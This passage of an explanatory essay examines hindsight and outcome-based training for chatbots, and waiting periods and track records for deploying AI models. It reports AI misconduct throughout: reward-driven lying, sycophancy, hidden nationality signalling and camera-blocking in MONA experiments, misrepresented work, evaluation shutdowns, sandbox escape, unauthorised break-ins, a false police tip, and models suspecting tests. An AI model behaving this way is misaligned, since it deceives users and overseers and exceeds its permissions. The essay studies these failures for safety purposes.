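Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and much of what they know may come from the chatbot. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot says so, it gets a mediocre rating. If it lies and says that a particular television has 8K, the shopper gives the chatbot five stars, buys the television and discovers the lie at home. Developers who train the chatbot on immediate ratings would therefore reward the lie more than the honest answer.

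Immediate feedback persists partly because it is easy to collect. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, notes that developers can simply ask people which of two replies is better but rarely measure what happens to those people later. People also tend to like agreement. In a *Science* study of AI advice on personal conflicts, reported by Stanford (2026), users preferred agreeable models, even though talking to them left users less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

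### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in *RLHS* as a choice between two ways of valuing an interaction. The foresight value is the benefit users expect, given what they believe after talking to the AI. The hindsight value is the expected benefit when a separate simulator predicts the consequences without relying on what the AI told the user.

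Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot's lie makes the shopper 95% sure that the television has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A simulator that puts that chance at 5% gives a hindsight value of −0.9. A more persuasive lie raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products of one type. The chatbot could see eight features of each product, but the shopper had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcome of each purchase and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers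 collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

They measured success by the shopper's "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the shopper's requirement scores −1. A product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

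The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with two common training methods. PPO used a second model trained to predict the ratings, and DPO used the comparisons directly.

| Training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

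An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight feedback made shoppers less satisfied but better off. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and online course advice.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot once before and once after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

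| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate feedback could not have revealed which chatbot was better. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and its statistical tests overstate the certainty by treating people who saw the same scenario as independent. The differences are still large. The study shows that knowing the outcome makes ratings more accurate, but because participants didn't buy real televisions or live with them for a year, it doesn't show that a simulator can predict outcomes that take a year to appear.

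### Can simulation replace waiting?

No real time passes in the training either, which is the method's main attraction. A simulator can produce a year's consequences in seconds. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words don't affect those mistakes and so it has no incentive to distort them.

That argument covers persuasion, but a chatbot can also benefit from a mistake it did not cause. Suppose a simulator overestimates the life of one brand of television by five years. Training will teach the chatbot to recommend that brand, and shoppers will get bad advice even though the chatbot never lied. Averaging over 10,000 comparisons tends to cancel out random errors, but it would not remove a consistent error like this one.

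Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes of its own advice. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But this was an easy case, because the simulator mainly had to determine whether a product had a particular feature, which is much simpler than predicting whether someone will be happy in a new job.

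Other recent work suggests that language models are not yet good enough at predicting the effects of interventions, which is harder than extending trends. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested them on both in game worlds where the software could calculate the right answers, and they did well on trends but poorly on interventions. This weakness matters because advice is valuable only if it correctly predicts what will happen when someone follows it.

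The length of the simulation matters too. If monthly benefits lie between 0 and 1 and have a discount factor of γ, stopping after N months leaves out at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. A 12-month simulation could miss up to 2.5 of that, and a 36-month simulation could miss up to 0.2. This bound, which Liang and colleagues prove in a more general form, assumes that the simulated months are accurate. A longer simulation leaves out less but gives errors more time to build up.

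### What real users think later

The alternative is to ask people to rate the advice again after they have acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. If someone asks a chatbot about a trip and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

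Eight people used it for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downward, and users said this was because they had checked the advice against other sources or reconsidered their options. The result is only suggestive, because the p-value for trust was 0.045 and users rated conversations on six scales. If nothing had changed and the scales were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of a p-value below 0.05 on at least one scale.

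A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), shows a limit of later ratings. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for ones that risked giving users false beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some of the conversations also showed what happened after users took Claude's advice. When users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and later regretting it, ratings were well below average. When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average, even though some had acted on those beliefs. Experiencing the consequences therefore makes a rating more accurate only if the user recognises them as bad. Users chose whether to leave a rating, so these conversations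 may not be typical.

Developers can get hindsight sooner from the user's next message. If a chatbot suggests a command and the user replies that it produced an error, the reply reveals a consequence within minutes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies in which unrelated replies have almost no effect. This method takes few resources, but it misses consequences that appear after the conversation ends.

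### Forecasts that events settle

Developers can train a model to forecast using real outcomes without having to wait for them, because they can use questions whose answers are already known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, they chose a date before the market was due to close, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked it for a probability.

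The model's penalty was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is its probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The main danger is that the answer leaks into the training or the test. Turtel and colleagues took several precautions:

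- The model saw each training question only once, in date order, because a second pass would let it memorise the answers.
- Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had been settled.
- The test included only questions whose original closing date had passed. Otherwise, a question such as "Will the minister resign this year?" could enter the test early only if the answer was yes.
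- Another AI model looked for headlines that revealed later events, in case the news service had misdated an article.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also required every training event to be settled after the model's original training data ended. A separate model determined each outcome without seeing the forecasts. The news articles carried their publishers' dates, which are less reliable than an archive's.

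| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, before training | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Same model after training, seven forecasts combined | Same | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | Same | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | Same | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 | 0.218 |
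| Same model after training | Same | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | Same | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Training on outcomes made both models more accurate and better calibrated, although the first was still much less accurate than the market. The second had started out barely better than answering 50% every time. Both studies come from Lightning Rod Labs, which develops this training method, but other researchers report similar gains in calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search for its own evidence while filters blocked later information. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40%. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but the difference is too small to mean much on 265 questions.

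The way a developer processes the rewards can undo the benefit. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so 90% is the better answer on average. But many versions of group relative policy optimization rescale the rewards for each question, which makes both differences the same size. The 100% forecast then gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, with no larger penalty when it is wrong, and the model learns to be certain. In the 2025 study, a model trained with rescaling put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for one trained without it.

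Settled questions work best for short-term forecasts. The questions in *Future-as-Label* covered events days or weeks ahead. To practise five-year forecasts fairly, a model would need to know nothing about those five years, so its original training data would have to end at least five years ago. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that settled questions may already appear in a model's original training data.

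Advice is also harder to score than a forecast. An election has the same result whatever the model predicts. When someone follows advice to leave a job, nobody sees what would have happened if they had stayed.

### When a good result comes from a bad plan

Rewarding outcomes can also teach an AI plans that nobody understands. AlphaGo, for example, played a move in a famous game of Go that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Go has clear rules for deciding who won, but when the measure of success is imperfect, a baffling plan with an excellent score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure.

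Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, try to prevent this by removing later outcomes from the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

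In one of MONA's three test environments, an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera and score twice. If scoring once takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to score twice takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 the first way and 1.75 the second. Ordinary training passes the extra reward back to the step that blocked the camera. With MONA, that step earns nothing unless the overseer sees a good reason for it.

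In the second environment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs scored well on these but badly on a better set that it never saw. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

The third involved loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

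A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the model hid the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid it.

### The price of relying on approval

An agent trained with MONA would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems. Their experiments probably understate this drawback, because the extra reward in each environment came, by design, from cheating. In real work, some plans that an overseer doesn't understand would be good.

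Good approval is also hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the camera game. In the original data, one version of the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training, but after MONA training it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. That version used perfect approval, calculated from a known good strategy. When Heath replaced it with approval from a program that had learned from examples, the best agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals.

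Farquhar and colleagues argue against simulated hindsight. In the loan environment, they tried basing approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. Hindsight simulation has a similar weakness, because the simulated user reads the chatbot's words before acting. If the measure of a good outcome is flawed, the chatbot can learn to steer the user toward outcomes that the measure wrongly rates as good.

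But MONA doesn't solve the problem of the lying shop assistant, because the lie takes only one step and approval is a prediction that a persuasive agent can influence. Hindsight therefore seems better for advice with a clear result that the AI can't alter, such as whether a television has 8K, and approval for long tasks in which the agent could interfere with how people measure success.

### Scoring the steps or the result

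This disagreement is part of an older debate about whether to supervise outcomes or process. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the options. With outcome supervision, the learner sees every step of an attempt but gets a score only for the result. With process supervision, it also learns whether each step was correct. A compromise is to score every fifth or tenth step. Farquhar and colleagues trace process supervision for language models to Uesato and colleagues in 2022, whose work Lightman and colleagues developed further in 2023.

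One argument for scoring steps is that it makes credit assignment easier, but the advantage may be smaller than it seems. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a learner with only final scores can do nearly as well, with a penalty that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. That rules out exponential growth, but a quadratic penalty would still be 10,000 for a 100-step task.

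Outcome supervision can teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model learning to predict whether a solution is right must pick up information about which steps are right, if the result depends closely on the steps and there is no shortcut. This approach suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but it suits career advice much less well, because good reasoning often precedes a bad result.

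Step scores can also conflict with the final goal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains when an agent that maximizes its step scores will also get the best final result. One safe method is to reward changes in estimated progress. If a step raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, the agent gets 0.3. It loses 0.3 if it undoes the step, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

That guarantee is useful only if the final score measures the right thing. In the camera game, step scores that preserved the best final score would also preserve the cheating. MONA works because its step scores are designed to conflict with the outcome.

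### Harm, luck and other causes

Learning from real consequences means that some people experience bad ones. This is acceptable when the advice is about restaurants but not when a patient is at risk of suicide, so simulation has a strong advantage when harm is irreversible. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practised interviewing simulated patients. In 256 test cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model underestimated a patient's urgency less than half as often after training. It still failed in some cases where patients hid an acute risk behind ordinary complaints. Tests with simulated raters and patients in place of human ones correctly showed that training helped, but not by how much.

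Luck makes individual outcomes misleading. An event with a 70% chance is recorded as 0 or 1, which differs from the true chance by at least 0.3, while a market price of 65% is off by only 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of busy prediction markets than from final results. But the price is only an estimate of the true chance, so a model trained to match it will also learn the market's consistent mistakes.

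Most personal outcomes have many causes besides the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. After a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a personal matter, 75% said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. The follow-up came two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Someone who feels better by then might have felt better anyway, so the comparison with a control group is essential.

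Such comparisons need many people. If better advice raised the share of satisfied users from 50% to 55%, a trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Developers could use a trial of that size to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to score each reply.

Even a well-designed trial may not explain how an effect arose. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed hospital outpatients who had used a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Three to six months later, their use of care was no different from a control group's, but the chatbot still affected which tests they received, even though they no longer had access to it. They may have turned to other AI tools, or the one conversation may have changed what they asked doctors for.

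Finally, someone has to decide which consequences count. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term benefit must state whose welfare they mean, over what period and by whose values. Otherwise they risk paternalism, where an AI overrides what users want now in favor of what it predicts they will want later. Even one person's later judgments can conflict. Someone who leaves a secure job may regret it after a month, when money is short, but be glad of it after two years.

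## Waiting periods and track records for AI models

Most of the consequences of releasing a model appear only after the developer has decided to release it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages to try to learn about them gradually.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the smallest of four sizes in February 2019, the two middle sizes in May and August, and the largest, more than 12 times the size of the smallest, on November 5. Between stages, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and outside researchers studied the versions already available.

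In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

The survey was useful because it measured how much each increase in size added. The lack of known misuse was weaker evidence, since a fake review written by GPT-2 looks much like any other fake review. Each period without known misuse also involved smaller models than the one OpenAI was about to release. Still, nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so starting with the least capable version made sense. The plan's main weakness was that OpenAI couldn't stop others from replicating the model. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published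 their own full-size copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### A 24-hour review before internal use

By 2026 a new model could do damage before its public release, because developers let models work as agents inside their own systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners, was the first model the company reviewed for a set period before letting its staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that staff had previously received each new version as soon as tests during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company wanted some assurance the model wouldn't act against Anthropic from the inside.

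For 24 hours, only a small group could test the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the internal tools that let a model act on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen assessments at once. An automated tester put the model in many invented situations, then repeated this while researchers suppressed internal signs that the model suspected a test. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the restrictions.

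The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with theft even under pressure. But it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. Staff began using the model on February 24.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. By the time Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, it had seen a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted a user's internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. In a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and message a researcher.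 It did both, then posted details of its method on several public sites without being asked.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this kind of behaviour. The automated tester couldn't convincingly imitate the long sessions in which the behaviour arose, and many of the worst actions were so rare that finding them required a large number of sessions. Restricting access to a few people limited the risk but also the variety of tasks. The short deadline encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

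More days of the same testing would have made the rarest faults only slightly easier to find. Monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up a forbidden action in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. A team that examined 100,000 such sessions would have had at most about a 10% chance of seeing one.

A limited trial among staff might have been more informative. If 36 incidents had been spread evenly over the six weeks, a two-week trial with a tenth of the staff would have turned up about one, and probably more, since the early versions caused most of them. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff use. That should make it a better check for obvious danger, but passing it would still justify only cautious use.

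### Waiting 14 days, or 60 to 90

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this commitment and Amodei's proposal for a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

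Both waits are mainly a way to slow progress. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones still, with less and less human involvement. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. By that reasoning, a wait can succeed even if nobody learns anything new about the model being held back.

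The wait could still provide some evidence about the model. The commitment restricts only capabilities research, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Anthropic's safety and security teams may use the model during the 14 days. But as worded, the commitment doesn't require the model to pass a test before capabilities research begins on day 15.

Two of Anthropic's other measures depend on results. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'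 on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. These measures are closer to verification than a fixed wait is, although Anthropic itself decides when it is satisfied.

The legal wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. A definition in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) would close this gap by letting a company use only models no more capable than those it had trained a set time earlier, such as two months. A law would also have to specify when the wait starts. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview while the company was still adjusting its training, so a wait that starts at the end of training could come too late.

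### How much delay a wait causes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much these waits would delay several milestones. The first two columns below show the group's estimates, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

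| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimates for a 14-day wait assume that it stays in force for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Those for waits of 60 to 90 days assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The two studies have fairly similar results, but neither confirms the other because both depend on the same underlying model.

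The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation. But it is much shorter than the sum of all the waits, since research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the old model completes work that the new one would have done in w/s days, so the wait costs only

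w·(1 − 1/s)

days. The next table applies this to six generations, assuming that no wait lasts until the next model is ready.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Total delay from 14-day waits | Total delay from 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14 days | 60 days |
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 120 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days |
| Research stops completely during the wait | 84 days | 360 days |

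The last row includes the calculation that Häggström uses to criticise Anthropic. He assumes that six more generations would bring AI beyond human control and that no progress happens during the waits, and concludes that 14-day waits would gain humanity at most 84 days. The true gain is probably smaller. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That speed-up comes from all AI assistance combined. If one new model raised it from 2 to 2.4, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and each 14-day wait would delay progress by just over two days.

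The critics are right that 14 days gains very little time. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that time. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether, whatever its competitors do. Lifland recommends a longer wait and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international agreement, but he sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

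Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A company that voluntarily waited a long time could also fall behind its competitors, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These are good reasons to start with a short wait, but they don't make a short wait effective. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor may also reach each milestone first.

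Restricting computing power might slow AI progress more than waiting periods would. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* judges such caps to be about as effective as waiting periods or slightly better. It favors combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

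The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during those six weeks. The security work that the delay allows is a stronger reason for it than the postponement is.

### How long faults stay hidden

If a developer uses a waiting period as evidence of safety, its length should depend on how long problems take to detect. In known cases, detection has taken from a few days to more than half a year.

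OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. The company began restoring the old version three days later, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and anyone could notice the fault by reading a few replies. Immediate feedback can still miss such faults. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it.

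A fault that affects one stranger is much harder to notice. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

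Detection may have taken less than 81 days, since Anthropic could have discovered the tip before notifying the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. But the same delay could have been much more serious if the model had repeatedly submitted believable tips.

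The longest of these delays came to light after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Nine days later, Anthropic announced three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

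That search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff preparing material for METR in August found overlooked transcripts (records of what the model did). The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, so the break-in went undetected for between six and eight months.

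The next table shows the share of faults that would be detected during waits of different lengths if detection took as long on average as it did in these cases. It uses the constant-rate formula, with a detection time of 200 days for the January incident.

| Average detection delay | Found within 1 day | Within 14 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with GPT-4o | 28% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
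| 81 days, as with the false tip | 1% | 16% | 52% | 67% |
| 200 days, as with the January incident | 0.5% | 7% | 26% | 36% |

Two weeks without complaints is therefore good evidence that a popular chatbot has no obvious fault, but poor evidence that an agent is free of rare misconduct. Three cases are too few to establish typical delays, though, and the detection rate isn't constant. Nobody found the January incident for six months, and then two searches within a few weeks were enough to find it. Searching regularly would have done more to shorten that delay than waiting longer.

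### Exposure with many copies

A widely used model gains exposure quickly because thousands of copies can work at the same time. Suppose 100,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day. By the rule of three, one day without a fault would put the fault rate below about 1.5 in a million, provided the tasks were independent and somebody noticed every fault. If people noticed only 1% of faults, the limit would rise to 1.5 in 10,000.

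The same scale also multiplies the damage. A fault that happens once in a million tasks would happen about twice a day among these agents, or about 160 times in the 81 days before Anthropic told the police about the false tip. A small first release would limit the damage, as with the gradual introduction of self-driving cars.

Sessions in which a fault was impossible don't count as exposure. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but that rate understates the danger because a model can't break into an outside company's system from a session with no internet connection.

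The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't overlooked many similar incidents. It found the four known cases again, which tests the search in the same way that planted faults test a detection method. But four cases are too few to establish a precise detection rate, and they may have been easier to recognise than any that remain unknown.

### When a new model replaces one with a clean record

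Developers replace models so often that few build up long records of their own. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A company that wants 60 days of evidence about a model before giving it important work may have to choose one that has already been replaced several times, or rely partly on the records of earlier models.

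Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside Mythos Preview in April, uses earlier models' track records as evidence about the company's methods. Anthropic reasons that those models weren't good enough at concealment to hide harmful goals across so much use, so people would probably have seen warning signs if the models had pursued such goals. Nobody had, which suggests that the company's methods tend to produce models without harmful goals.

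Anthropic gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. The argument also weakens as models get better at concealment. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle behave well for months after its release to avoid being caught, but considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

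When Anthropic made this argument in April, it didn't yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident doesn't refute the argument, which concerns lasting hidden goals, and the model had been told it was working in a simulation. But the company's record looked cleaner than it was because nobody had examined the relevant transcripts.

A simple calculation shows how evidence weakens between versions. Suppose an untested model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, and a long clean record has reduced the figure for its predecessor to 0.1%. If there is an 80% chance that the record applies equally to the new model, and otherwise the record is irrelevant, the new model's chance of having the fault is

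0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

Even a perfect record for the old model could not reduce this below 0.2%. The 80% is a judgment, and it should be lower after a large change in training or ability. A model's name is a poor guide to how much it has changed. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o after an update that made the model more flattering, so a customer who counted the model's age from its original release would have treated a days-old change as almost a year old.

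Old records also become less relevant when people give models longer and harder tasks. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one is 0.2% in a 20-step task and 18% in a 2,000-step task. Hundreds of clean short tasks would provide little reassurance about the long ones, even if the agent hadn't changed. Some faults may appear only in long tasks, for example when an agent meets an obstacle after hours of work and looks for a way around it.

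Mythos Preview could seem safer than Opus 4.6 in tests and still cause more alarming incidents, partly because it was more capable. Anthropic found that it behaved harmfully less often but could do more damage when it did. Staff also gave it new kinds of work. A fair comparison would use the expected harm from each model in the work it will actually do, which a count of incidents doesn't measure.

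### Models that suspect a test

A clean test record is less useful if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests. The company judged this rate low enough for the tests to remain informative alongside its other evidence.

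If the model suspects a test in 29% of 1,000 clean transcripts and always behaves well when suspicious, only 710 of them are useful evidence, and the rule of three's limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.42%. That would be a minor problem, but it becomes much worse if suspicion is concentrated in the tests that matter most. Suppose only 100 of the transcripts give the model an opportunity for serious misconduct, and it suspects a test in 90 of them. The overall rate of suspicion could still be 29%, but only ten useful trials remain, too few to rule out a 25% failure rate.

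Dramatic opportunities to misbehave may well look more artificial than routine work, so developers should report separately how often the model suspects a test in those cases. They can also partly address the problem by suppressing the signs of suspicion inside the model, as Anthropic did during the 24-hour review. Replaying real requests makes a test look more like ordinary work, but a replay can't show everything that would have happened if the model had chosen differently.

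A model that mistakes real life for a test can also be dangerous. In all four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real may behave well in a convincing test and then behave worse in a real situation that it thinks is a test. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's suspicion that it is being tested always makes it look safer than it is.

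### Users who give agents more freedom

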